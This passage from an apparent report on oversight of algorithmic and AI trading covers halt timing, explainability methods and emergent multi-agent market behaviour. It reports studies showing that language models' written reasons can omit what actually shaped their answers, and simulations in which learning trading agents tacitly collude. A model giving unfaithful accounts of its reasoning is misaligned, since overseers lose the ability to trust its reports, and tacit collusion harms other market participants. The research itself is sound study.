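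These are minimum times for someone who already knows what the signal means and how to respond. Neither paper reports measured times for diagnosing a trading problem, deciding what to do, or getting authority to act, and those steps probably take longest. Real events give only a rough idea of how long they take. In 2010, firms whose systems had paused needed up to about 15 minutes to check their data and resume trading, and in 2012 Knight Capital, a US trading firm, took 45 minutes to stop a faulty program.

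If a program loses money at a steady rate, the delays simply add up:

**loss before the halt = loss per second × (noticing + diagnosing + deciding + getting authority + acting)**

Suppose a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 100 shares, and loses two cents on every share. It loses $2,000 a second. If the operator needs 100 seconds to stop it, the bill might look like this:

| Step | Seconds | Cost |
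|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 20 | $40,000 |
| Diagnosing | 40 | $80,000 |
| Deciding | 10 | $20,000 |
| Getting authority | 25 | $50,000 |
| Acting | 5 | $10,000 |
| Total | 100 | $200,000 |

An automatic limit that takes 50 milliseconds would stop the same program after it had lost $100.

Faster reflexes would barely change the operator's total. Letting her stop any program without asking permission saves $50,000. Halting first and investigating afterwards saves another $80,000, but this only makes sense when halting is fairly safe whatever the cause.

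The $100 figure is right only if the fault triggers the automatic limit at once. A limit on the number of orders can work that quickly if the program normally sends 50 a second, but a limit on losses can't, because a trading firm often loses $100 in the ordinary course of business. If the firm sets the loss limit at $30,000 to avoid constant false alarms, the program reaches it after 15 seconds and the total loss is $30,100. This is still much less than $200,000, but the ratio is about 7 to one instead of 2,000 to one.

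The formula also assumes a constant loss rate, but losses speed up as a cascade grows. If the rate started at $2,000 a second and doubled every 20 seconds, the firm would lose about $1.8 million in 100 seconds, more than half of it in the last 20, so a short delay near the end can cost more than a long one at the beginning.

### The ironies of automation

Someone who has spent months watching a program work properly would probably need more than forty seconds to diagnose a fault. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, about chemical plants, steelworks and aircraft. Designers often automated a process because they thought its operators were unreliable, but they still expected those operators to take over when the automation failed. As systems became more advanced, more depended on operators who by then had little to do with running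 them.

Baxter and Cartlidge apply her argument to trading. Traders who no longer execute trades themselves lose the skill through lack of practice, while the markets keep changing. They also lose situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it implies and what is likely to come next. Traders who only supervise don't build up this knowledge by placing orders, so they have to piece it together after the alert, when delay costs the most.

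Watching more closely would help little, because people have difficulty keeping their attention on a largely unchanging display for more than about 30 minutes. Alarms can help, but then somebody has to check that the alarms work. Operators of a system that rarely fails also get almost no practice in dealing with failures, so Bainbridge argues that the most reliable systems need the most spending on operator training.

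Baxter and Cartlidge reason largely from other industries and do not measure how traders perform in an emergency. They describe a small 2012 experiment by Cartlidge and the computer scientist Dave Cliff, in which people and trading robots shared a simulated market. When the fastest robots responded within 100 milliseconds, people and robots traded with each other less than they would have in a fully mixed market. Slowing the robots reduced this separation.

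The most relevant result for an operator was accidental. In the first round, a programming error made the robots trade at prices far from where supply and demand balanced. Although the market was very simple, nobody noticed the error during trading, and the researchers found it only when they analysed the data afterwards. They had not, however, designed the experiment to test how well people detect faults.

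### How far the comparison with aviation goes

Baxter and Cartlidge think trading can learn from aviation, which has automated heavily and kept a very good safety record. Pilots retrain regularly, controllers spend limited periods at their screens, and regulators expect software to meet a recognised standard before aircraft use it. After an accident, an agency independent of the regulator investigates. Some of these practices would carry over to trading easily. However fast markets move, a firm can rehearse a halt every few months and a government can appoint independent investigators.

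Other parts carry over less well. Limited shifts keep air traffic controllers alert, but even a fully alert trader cannot follow thousands of orders a second, as Baxter and Cartlidge acknowledge. Aircraft have to queue for a limited number of runways, which gives people time to coordinate, but electronic markets have no comparable bottleneck. A trading firm can also profit from a competitor's malfunctioning program, possibly before the program's owner notices, whereas airlines don't make money by interfering with another airline's aircraft in trouble.

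Trading algorithms are difficult to certify because firms typically introduce new ones every few weeks. In aviation, engineers conceived one data link in 1975, and it became compulsory for aircraft flying by visual rules in Europe only in 2005. A review on anything like that schedule would finish long after the trading firm had replaced the program, so regulators would have to certify something longer-lasting, such as the firm's testing process or its limits.

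A risk officer who stops a trading program can often leave it off for ten minutes while she finds out what happened, whereas a pilot who disconnects the autopilot has to fly the aircraft, which takes manual skill. Bainbridge's irony therefore applies less to the halt itself than to what follows, when someone has to sell an unwanted position by hand or decide whether to restart. It also applies less to an execution algorithm than to a market maker, whose half-finished trades can go on losing money after the program stops.

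Baxter and Cartlidge would let a single faulty system shut down automatically, but they want some manual control and coordination before anyone closes a trading venue or a whole market. That makes sense for closing a market for the day, but it would have been a poor rule for the CME's five-second pause in 2010, because traders, regulators and exchange staff could hardly have coordinated during the 15-second plunge before it.

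### What a person can do at each speed

Measured reaction times and known events suggest a rough division of cascades by how much time they leave a person. The boundaries are judgements, because nobody has timed operators through all five steps of a real cascade.

| How long the cascade lasts | What a person can do during it | What the firm or exchange needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Microseconds to about a second | Nothing useful | Pre-trade controls and automatic limits |
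| Several seconds to half a minute | Press a kill switch, if already watching | Standing authority and a simple rule for when to use it |
| Minutes | Check positions and data, stop one program, call the exchange | A rehearsed procedure and a list of who runs each program |
| Hours | Diagnose the fault, consult others, trade by hand, decide on a restart | Staff who understand both the program and the market |

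In the first row, checks have to run as fast as the trading. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) cites the authors' earlier work for this principle and extends it to AI systems that keep changing after approval. People still choose the limits, but they have to choose them in advance.

An operator also can't tell at the beginning which row of the table a cascade will fit. A decline can last several minutes and then produce its worst losses in a few seconds, as the E-mini's did just before the pause. If she uses those minutes to look for the cause, she may have no time left to act on what she finds.

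The best opportunity to intervene sometimes comes before prices have moved much. In 2010, the fund company's supervisors had nine minutes between the start of the sale and the steepest part of the fall. They could have paused the algorithm or lowered its target, but they may have seen no reason to, because it was selling at the rate they had chosen. The number of contracts it sold per minute was a better warning sign. It sold about 2,700 per minute before the low, compared with fewer than 250 in the company's earlier sale.

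## What can be explained about a single trading model

The risk officer whose program sold 120,000 shares in ten minutes could see that its volume forecast had jumped, but nobody on her desk knew why. There are several ways to find out. They take from microseconds to minutes, and some produce plausible but wrong explanations. Researchers developed most of them for other models, such as those that assess loans or recognise images, and there are still few tests on trading models.

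### Models that a person can read

A firm can avoid the problem by building a model simple enough to read. The simplest is a single rule, such as "buy if the best offers to buy are for more shares than the best offers to sell." A decision tree chains such rules together, applying yes-or-no tests to the inputs until it reaches a decision. An additive model scores each input separately and adds up the scores.

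These models need no extra time to explain, and the explanation is faithful because it is the model itself. But they become harder to read as they grow. A tree with five levels of questions has at most 32 endings, while one with twenty levels can have more than a million. Additive models are easier to read when there are many inputs, but in their plain form they can't represent how one input changes the effect of another. For example, heavy selling does far more damage when few offers to buy remain, but a plain additive model gives the selling the same score either way. The designer can add a term for the pair, but has to know beforehand that the pair matters.

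A readable model can also depend on inputs from a model that is hard to interpret. If a decision tree sells faster whenever a neural network forecasts high volume, the risk officer can follow every branch and still not know why the forecast jumped.

Being able to read a model also does not show that it is right. *AIMM-X* (Neela, 2026) presents a market surveillance score that an analyst can split into the contributions of six factors. The system flagged 233 suspicious periods in one year of daily data on 24 stocks. The analyst can see why it flagged each one, but nobody knows how many of the alerts were correct because there is no reliable list of which periods involved manipulation. Neela therefore presents the alerts as leads for a person to investigate.

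### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

When a model is too complicated to read, feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to a particular output. The method requires the trained model, the inputs that produced the output, and some typical inputs for comparison. The most widely used version relies on Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for games with several players. Many people know it as SHAP, the name of a later family of machine-learning methods.

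Suppose a model forecasts what share of the day's trading will happen in the next half hour, using only recent volume and the number of news stories. It forecasts 8% on a typical morning. It would forecast 20% with today's volume and typical news, 12% with typical volume and today's news, and 40% with today's values for both. Volume adds 12 points if we change it first and 28 if we change it second, for an average of 20. News adds 4 points if we change it first and 20 if we change it second, for an average of 12. The two averages add up to the full rise of 32 points.

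With more inputs, the method averages over every order in which they could change. The general formula, which Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, applies to credit models, is:

**contribution of input j = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S + j) − f(S) ]**

Here n is the number of inputs, and S is any group of inputs without j. The term f(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have today's values. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j, and the sum covers every S.

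Each input is either in a group or out of it, so every additional input doubles the number of groups. If the model takes a microsecond to run, the cost of an exact answer looks like this:

| Inputs | Model evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 millisecond |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 second |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 18 minutes |
| 50 | 1.13 quadrillion | 36 years |

The calculation usually takes longer than this, because the program fills in the missing inputs from many past cases and averages the results. With 100 past cases, the calculation for 20 inputs takes about 105 seconds.

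Trading models often have more than 20 inputs. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty*, trained a high-frequency market maker that tracks 14 quantities, including its inventory, recent price changes and the time left to trade, each over a window of recent observations. If each window held ten observations, the model would have 140 inputs. It also has four outputs to explain, because it chooses a price and a size for both buying and selling.

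A program can save time by trying only some orderings of the inputs. With 20 inputs, 1,000 random orderings need about 20,000 evaluations, which take about a fiftieth of a second, but the answer contains sampling error.

A faster method for models made of many decision trees needs no sampling. It follows all the groups down each tree's branches together instead of running the model once per group. The number of steps grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the depth. A model with 1,000 trees, each with 64 leaves and six levels, needs about 2.3 million small steps, which should take a few milliseconds.

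The faster method still requires an assumption about the missing inputs. One version estimates them from how many training examples went down each branch, and crashes are rare in training data. Another fills them in from reference examples as if the inputs were independent. The gap between buying and selling prices tends to widen when standing offers disappear, so this version may run the model on a wide gap in a full order book, a combination that hardly ever occurs.

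Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk (2026), in *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure*, used the faster method on tree models that forecast price changes three seconds ahead. Their second-by-second data covered five cryptocurrencies from January 2022 to October 2025. The same kinds of inputs mattered most for all five: the imbalance between buying and selling, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and how far recent trades were from the midpoint of those prices. This agreement suggests that the explanations reflect more than noise, although all five cryptocurrencies traded on the same exchange and probably attracted some of the same traders.

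Attribution is also a useful check before a model goes live, when developers have days to look for faults. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) applies it to simulated traders with different goals, to verify that each relies on the signals its goal implies. For example, this check could reveal that a trader meant to follow trends ignores recent prices.

### Stable explanations and faithful ones

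Shapley contributions add up to the difference between the current output and the average one. If a model's output jumps between two nearly identical situations, at least some of the contributions must jump too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) makes this argument with an example in which age counts in favour of an outcome for one person and against it for another of almost the same age. An operator who sees only one explanation wouldn't know that a tiny change in the inputs could reverse it.

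*Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) measured how consistently explanations ranked each model's inputs across 30 random samples of 200 cases. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, a tree model scored 0.99 and a neural network that reads sequences scored 0.50. The study used different explanation software for each model, so the neural network's lower score may have come from the software rather than the model.

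A third model, another kind of neural network, scored a perfect 1.00 for consistency but did worse on faithfulness. Its explanations ranked 64 compressed internal quantities rather than the original inputs. An explanation can therefore be the same every time without showing what produced the decision.

### Copying a learned policy into a simpler one

A trading agent's policy determines what it does in each situation. Researchers can train a simple model to imitate a complicated policy and then read the simple model. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a common way to do this with a decision tree. Researchers record the agent's choices and fit a tree to them. They then let the tree act, which leads to situations the agent never reached, and run the agent's policy to see what it would do there. They add these actions to the data, fit a new tree,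 and repeat the process several times.

The first tree is often too large to read. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) removes branches step by step and measures performance after each cut, so developers can see how much is lost. The work is not about trading, but a firm could use the same procedure on a trading policy. Making the copy might take hours, but a small finished tree produces its output in about a microsecond.

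In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) copied a trading agent's policy into a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The agent used order-book data to decide whether to buy one unit, sell one unit or do nothing. At most times this choice hardly affects later profit, so their method gives more importance to the moments when it makes a large difference.

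The copy came close to a simple rule: buy if the best offers to buy are larger than the best offers to sell, and sell if they are smaller. Dispoto and colleagues call the copy's performance satisfactory, but show the loss of profit only in a chart. They also assumed trading was free. A rule that may reverse its position whenever the imbalance changes could trade very often, and even small fees might use up its profits.

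A second method of explaining the same agent gave a different result from the copy. The agent consisted of tree models, and a standard measure of input importance rated most of their inputs as highly important, while the copy relied mainly on two. Perhaps the other inputs matter in ways that a linear model can't represent, or perhaps the standard measure overstated their importance. The two methods also show different things, since the standard measure concerns which inputs the agent uses, while the copy shows which are enough to imitate it. A risk officer who saw only one of these results would have no reason to suspect that the other differed.

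A copy that nearly always matches its original may still fail to match it during a crash. A US trading day for shares lasts 23,400 seconds, and the steep part of the 2010 crash lasted about 270. A copy that matched its original in 98.8% of that day's seconds could have been wrong throughout the fall. Giving more weight to important moments helps only if the agent's training data contained moments like that fall.

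In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech he gave as a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, Hall (2024) pointed out that the same simplified explanation can fit several subtly different models. He argued that a manager who chooses a complex model over a simple one is responsible for whatever the simplified explanation leaves out. This is a sensible way to assign blame afterwards, but it doesn't help the manager identify those omissions beforehand.

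### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. The risk officer might learn that the program would have kept its usual pace if recorded volume in the previous minute had been 30% lower. She could then check whether the volume figure was correct. Trying 1,000 changes takes about a millisecond if each run of the model takes a microsecond.

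There are usually many such changes, and the smallest is not always meaningful. Hall describes an image-recognition experiment in which tiny alterations to a picture of a panda, invisible to people, made a neural network confidently label it a gibbon. He asks whether a tiny change in prices could similarly turn a trading model's "buy" into a "strong sell." A counterfactual search might find such a change, but it would be extremely hard for a person to tell whether the model had made an error or detected something real.

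Sometimes the answer would be clear. During a crypto crash on 10 October 2025, Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk's model forecast a price rise because of one large buy order, and in their simulation it traded on that forecast immediately. A counterfactual explanation could have shown the operator that the decision depended on that single order, so anyone willing to place and cancel a large order could mislead the program, as Sarao did to other traders' programs.

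### Looking inside the network

The methods so far mostly examine a model's inputs and outputs. Other researchers study the numbers inside it. *Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model* (Mohl, Bismuth and colleagues, 2026) examines a network that learned to predict the next message in a stream of orders, cancellations and trades. The network had 8.2 million parameters and was trained on data for eight large US stocks from 2022 to 2025. It does not trade, but a trading system could use a similar network to represent the market.

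The network was not given the order book. Mohl and colleagues tested whether it still represented the balance of buying and selling pressure by fitting a simple formula, called a probe, to estimate that balance from the network's internal numbers. The probe explained 59% of the variation in recent pressure on Google's shares in January 2026, a month outside the training data. It explained only 1% in an identical network with random, untrained values, and a snapshot of the actual order book explained 12%.

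A probe can show that a network contains information, but not whether the network uses it. So Mohl and colleagues also changed the network's internal numbers in the direction that stood for more buying or more selling. The network's estimated probability that the next message would be a buy moved from 0.42 at one extreme to 0.61 at the other. Random changes of the same size had no comparable effect, which is good evidence of cause and effect.

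But when the changed network generated 50 messages of its own, its behaviour only partly matched the change. Pushing it towards selling produced more selling but no clear fall in price. Pushing it towards volatility made it predict more volatile prices, but the messages it generated did not produce them. The information a network has recorded about the market is therefore a poor guide to what it will do next.

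Once researchers have fitted a probe, using it takes about 65,000 multiplications, which should take well under a millisecond, so it could run while a model trades. However, the probe largely missed extreme bursts of buying or selling. On two of the eight stocks, it explained almost nothing by the usual measure, because a few bursts made up so much of the variation. It did much better when Mohl and colleagues limited the influence of the bursts, but operators need to know about those bursts during a cascade.

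### The reasons a language model writes

A language-model agent can describe its reasons in ordinary sentences. Aldridge and colleagues survey several designs in which the agent either writes out its reasoning before acting or reviews its earlier decisions. One design, FinMem, retrieves stored news and reports from several layers of memory and combines them with current market data. According to the survey, this design makes trading more interpretable.

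When a trading agent runs on a language model, its log shows which documents it retrieved and which orders it sent. The model also generates the agent's explanation of why it sold, and that explanation may not describe what led to the sale.

Experiments outside trading show that a language model's stated reasons for an answer can differ from what influenced it. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints into questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. Newer models may do better, but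 a firm would need evidence for the model it uses.

A firm could test an agent's explanation by changing the supposed cause. If an agent says that it sold because of weak earnings, the firm can remove the earnings report and run the same decision again 20 times. If the agent still sells in 19 of them, the report probably did not make the difference, although it may have been one of several sufficient reasons. At five seconds each, the 20 runs take 100 seconds, or less if they run in parallel. The firm has to repeat the test because the same model can respond differently to the same request. *Shapley in Context* (2026) addresses a related problem by checking whether the ranking of inputs stays consistent when a language model's output varies between calls.

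### Explanations under market stress

Published tests on trading models do not appear to have measured whether explanations stay faithful during a crash. Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk came close when they simulated trading through the October 2025 crash, but they analysed the model's forecasts and profits, not the quality of its explanations. In their simulation, the model bet on a fall and held its position for about 20 seconds instead of the usual one or two. An operator who knew only that order imbalance was usually the most important input would not have known that the program was about to hold a position ten times longer than normal.

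Explanations of some other models change under stress. *Causal and Predictive Modeling of Short-Horizon Market Risk and Systematic Alpha Generation* (2025) found that a model estimating the risk of a crash each week relied most on signals from commodity markets in crash weeks and on signals from currency markets in other weeks. An operator who learned what drives such a model from ordinary weeks would watch the wrong signals during a crash.

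Baviskar proposes a way to score how well explanations of credit models hold up when somebody deliberately alters the inputs. These alterations damaged the models' performance almost twice as much in stressed periods as in calm ones. But Baviskar trained a separate model for each kind of period, so part of the difference may come from the models. The models also performed nearly perfectly before any alteration, which is unusual for credit risk and suggests that the task was too easy.

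A better test for trading would be to replay the inputs from a past crash, change the ones the explanation ranked highest, and check whether the model's decision changes as the explanation implied. Firms have the data to do this with their own models.

### What the methods tell an operator

The risk officer can see a program's orders and positions on her screen, so she does not need these methods to find out what it is doing. She also cannot use them to predict what will happen if she stops it. In Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk's simulation of the October crash, two strategies used the same forecasts, but the one that traded immediately made money, while the one that placed standing offers and waited lost money. The explanation of the forecasts would have been identical for both.

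The methods differ on the other two questions. The times below are rough calculations from the examples above and leave out the time a person needs to read the result.

| Method | Time per explanation | Why is it doing that? | What will it do next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, small tree or additive model | Microseconds | Exact answer | Exact answer for any inputs she supplies |
| Exact Shapley values, 20 inputs | A second or more | Shows which inputs moved the output | Little help |
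| Shapley values for tree models | Milliseconds | The same, depending on how it treats missing inputs | Little help |
| Simple copy of a policy | Microseconds, after long preparation | Approximate answer | Approximate answer, weakest in rare conditions |
| Counterfactual | Milliseconds | Shows one change that would have mattered | Warns of a change that could reverse the decision |
| Probe of internal numbers | Under a millisecond, after preparation | Shows what information the network holds | Weak evidence |
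| Written reasons | Seconds | Unreliable without further tests | States a plan that the agent may not follow |

The operator can answer both questions well only with the readable models. Even then, she has to supply the next inputs herself, and during a cascade those inputs depend on what everyone else's programs do.

### Whether explanations help people overrule a model

A correct explanation is useful to an operator only if it improves her decision. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested this with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. All of them used the same model, but some saw how it calculated its estimates, and others saw only the results.

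Participants who saw a readable model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But seeing the calculation made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. For a risk officer, noticing large mistakes is more important than predicting the output.

Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a related problem, over-reliance, when people judged reviews and answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and did not improve overall performance.

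Neither experiment involved professional traders or rapidly falling prices. Traders know their markets much better than most participants knew apartment prices, which might help them notice a model's faults. Time pressure could make them miss more, since a neat chart gives a busy person a reason to stop checking. The experiments still undermine the assumption that adding an explanation to the screen can only help. A firm could test its own staff by replaying past trading days with some faults added and comparing how many they catch with and without explanations.

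### Whether to require readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that if an explanation matched a complicated model in every case, it could replace the model. An explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere, and users may not know where. She also disputes that readable models are necessarily less accurate, especially when the inputs are meaningful quantities rather than something like image pixels. Her main examples come from medicine and criminal justice.

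Some evidence from trading supports her. Dispoto and colleagues' agent was complicated, but it had learned something close to a one-sentence rule. Hall cites a survey by the Dutch financial regulator that found trading firms mostly used linear and logistic regression, which are fairly easy to interpret, rather than neural networks. He also describes a compromise in which firms use deep learning to discover trading signals, then put those signals into a more traditional and predictable program. He understood this to be common practice in 2024.

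The opposite view is that testing and hard limits protect the market better than explanations do. The 2010 crash supports this view. Anyone could have read the fund's 9% volume rule in a few seconds. The fund's supervisors could have predicted how the algorithm would respond to any given volume, but not how the rest of the market would respond to the algorithm. A limit on contracts sold per minute would have slowed the program even if nobody had understood the danger.

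Hall partly agrees. He thinks firms can't fully remove the risk of unpredictable behaviour, so trading models need internal stop limits, human oversight and a kill switch. But a limit on losses won't stop a program that makes money by pushing prices down, and somebody has to know enough about a model to decide what to limit.

Limits are more useful than readable models for an emergency halt, but readable models are more useful for approving or restarting a program. A firm gives up little by choosing a readable model if it trades almost as well as a less readable one. It is unclear how often this is true in live markets, because Dispoto and colleagues measured the loss in performance in a simulation where trading was free.

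A legal requirement would also need a definition of "readable" that excludes a decision tree with a million endings. One option is to test whether the staff who supervise the model can predict what it will do in a set of unfamiliar situations, including some from past crashes.

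## Why explaining each system does not explain the market

Even if regulators required readable models and two firms complied with rules that fit on one line, the market could still collapse in a way neither firm could have foreseen from its own rule.

### Two readable rules

Suppose a share trades at $50 and its price falls by a cent for every 1,000 shares sold. Two firms trade it with programs that follow ordinary risk-management rules. Firm A manages a pension fund and wants to limit its losses, so its program sells 600 shares for each cent the price fell in the previous second. Firm B has sold its clients options that pay out if the share drops, so to protect itself, its program sells 700 shares for each cent the price fell in the previous second.

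Now another investor sells 10,000 shares, and the price drops by 10 cents. If only Firm A's program is running, it sells 6,000 shares in the next second, then 3,600, then 2,160, and the price settles 25 cents below where it started. If only Firm B's program is running, the price settles 33 cents below. But if both are running, together they sell 13,000 shares in the next second. The price drops by another 13 cents, more than the fall they were reacting to. They then sell 16,900 shares, then 21,970. By the tenth second the price has lost $4.26, and each second's fall is 30% larger than the last.

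The loop's gain is 0.6 with Firm A's rule alone and 0.7 with Firm B's alone. The gains add up, so the loop's gain with both rules is 1.3.

Firm A's tests would probably have missed this. The firm can replay its rule on past prices, but recorded prices don't react to new orders, and Firm B may have started running its program only last month. Feature attribution wouldn't help either. It would correctly trace all of Firm A's selling to the previous second's price change, but it would give the same explanation whether the market was settling or collapsing.

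### What Firm A would have to know

To predict the size of the fall, we would need to know not just Firm B's rule but also how many shares it can still sell and when its own limits will stop it. The figures below assume that Firm A never runs out of shares.

| Firm B's situation | Total fall in the price |
|---|---|
| Its program is switched off | 25 cents |
| It can sell 20,000 more shares | 75 cents |
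| It pauses once the price has dropped 50 cents | 95 cents |
| It can sell 200,000 more shares | $5.25 |

Firm A's risk officer has the same code on her screen in all four cases. One second after the investor's sale, she could notice that the price fell by 13 cents, although her own program's sales account for only six cents of the fall. Somebody else must have sold 7,000 shares, but she can't tell whether it was a program that will sell more if the price keeps falling or an investor who has finished selling.

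Firms have good reason to keep such facts secret, because a competitor who knew that Firm B had to sell into a falling market could sell first and buy the shares back more cheaply. A regulator could collect the rules in confidence, but someone would have to run them all together, with up-to-date positions, to see their combined effect.

Funds had this problem long before AI agents. In August 2007, one or more large funds that picked shares by formula had to sell quickly. According to a study by Khandani and Lo, their sales moved prices against other funds with similar portfolios, and losses spread among firms that had no formal connection. Aldridge and Krawciw cite the study and warn that a fund faces the same danger if competitors train similar models on the same public news. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) simulates a version of this for wealth management. Its AI agents all use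 the same market data and risk models, their combined orders move the price, and the new price feeds back into every agent's risk check.

### Programs that learn from one another

The two firms' rules stay the same from day to day, but a program that learns while it trades will adjust to its competitors' programs, which may be adjusting to it. Goldstein (2026) argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank forum, that analysing each algorithm alone is therefore not enough. He and his colleagues run simulations because, he writes, economic theory can't yet predict how such programs interact and researchers have no data on who uses which algorithm.

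They use Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimated earnings for each action in each situation. After every trade, it moves the relevant estimate part of the way towards what it earned. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, less often as training continues.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, gave this method to simulated speculators who receive information about what an asset is worth. The other participants were a market maker, long-term investors who don't respond to that information, and noise traders, who buy and sell for unrelated reasons. Speculators who trade heavily on good news push up the price they all pay. They would earn more if they all traded lightly, as a cartel would, but each can gain in the short run by trading more than the rest. The speculators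 couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. When there was either little noise trading or a lot of it, they still earned more than competing traders would, but not in between.

With little noise, heavy trading by any program shows in the price. The programs learned to trade lightly while the price stayed within a certain range and heavily once it moved outside, so a program that started trading heavily on its own soon lost more than it had gained. With a lot of noise, heavy trading sometimes lost money by chance, and programs that had such losses wrongly gave it up. Goldstein calls the first result "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity."

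An operator who read every entry in one program's table could tell that the program was cautious, but not that caution pays only because the other programs would react to any other strategy in ways that cut its profits.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, whereas the behaviour in the Wharton paper involved no agreement, communication or intent, according to its abstract. The objection to the word is fair, but whatever the behaviour is called, the simulated markets also became less liquid, which would leave them more vulnerable to a cascade.

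In later work, the same researchers let the programs plan ahead by predicting how their trades would change the market. Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, which summarises that work, lists two other groups in the simulated market: trend-followers, who buy because prices are rising, and arbitrageurs, who can trade only a limited amount. After good news, the programs bought together and pushed the price above the asset's value. The trend-followers then bought too, and the programs sold at a profit. Goldstein (2026) calls the ending a "crash-like reversal" in his slides, but a risk officer at one of these firms would have seen only a well-timed sale.

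Whether trading programs destabilize prices depends on the market. According to Aldridge and Krawciw's summary, planning programs create bubbles when trend-following is strong. In a related study, learning programs with imprecise information sometimes rode a bubble together and sometimes failed to coordinate, which kept prices steadier.

### Thirty investors and one fund

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compared Q-learning programs with language models in a fund that investors might rush to leave. Each of 50 investors owned one share, and 30 of them could either redeem it immediately for 1 or wait for the fund's investments to mature. The fund had to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1, so each redemption left less for those who stayed.

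Suppose the investments would return 1.30. An investor who waited would receive 1.30 if nobody else redeemed, but only 0.85 if the other 29 did. Redeeming was always better if the return was below 1.00, and waiting was always better if it was above about 1.53. Between those returns, the better choice depended on what the other investors did.

After 500,000 rounds of practice, the Q-learning programs were easy to predict because they all redeemed when the return was below about 1.12 and all waited when it was above. Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default, so that the fund paid either 2 or nothing, with the same average return as before. The programs now redeemed far too often, even when waiting was better regardless of what the others did.

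This happens because of how the programs learn. Suppose the fund pays 2 with a probability of 80%, so that waiting is worth 1.60 on average if nobody redeems. Each default lowers a program's estimate of that value by a tenth. Five defaults in a row would bring it down to 0.94, less than the certain 1 from redeeming. The chance of this is only 1 in 3,125 for any given five rounds, but it is likely to happen over a long training period. From then on the program usually redeems, so it rarely receives the payoffs from waiting that would raise its estimate again.

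The language-model investors, which all ran on DeepSeek's R1, avoided this mistake because they calculated the average return. They had trouble in the middle range, where some redeemed and others waited, even though all 30 received the same instructions and Anand and colleagues had set the model to answer as consistently as possible. Some wrote that everyone would see the benefit of waiting, while others assumed that each investor was equally likely to stay or go. Each argument was reasonable, but an operator who read one would not have known what the other 29 investors would do.

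The disagreement disappeared when each investor received a slightly different private estimate of the fund's prospects. All 30 then reasoned that they should redeem if their estimate was below a certain threshold. In one case 16 redeemed and 14 waited, but only because their estimates differed. (These descriptions come from a second language model that sorted the investors' written reasoning, which may not show what produced their decisions.)

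### Whether AI traders follow the crowd

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee found that language models followed other traders less than people do. They took a 2009 experiment on financial professionals and repeated it with four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3. Each trader received a private signal, correct 70% of the time, about whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. The trader also saw earlier trades, then decided whether to buy, sell or do nothing.

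In one version, copying others could be profitable because the market maker adjusted the price too slowly. Informed traders knew that earlier trades very probably came from other informed traders, but the market maker thought this unlikely. In one example, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Given those trades, the asset was worth 96 to a trader with a good signal and 83 to one with a bad signal, so both should have bought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored the earlier trades. It valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, so it would have sold on the bad signal.

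| Decision | Human professionals | Language models | Language models guided to maximise profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Followed the crowd whatever their signal | 6% | 0% | 47% |

The models therefore avoided herding partly because they missed a chance to make more profit. The models herded in almost half of cases when Hansen and Lee explicitly guided them towards the most profitable decisions. Trading firms want profitable decisions, so they have a reason to give their agents similar guidance.

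The models' independence also depended on which colours represented good and bad news. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the models followed their signals 99% of the time. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, this dropped to 51%, and in a quarter of cases the models did the opposite of what their signals implied.

### Models that change in company

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, also found that language models were steadier than people. The models priced an asset close to its underlying value and showed only a weak tendency to form bubbles. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models and got much more varied results.

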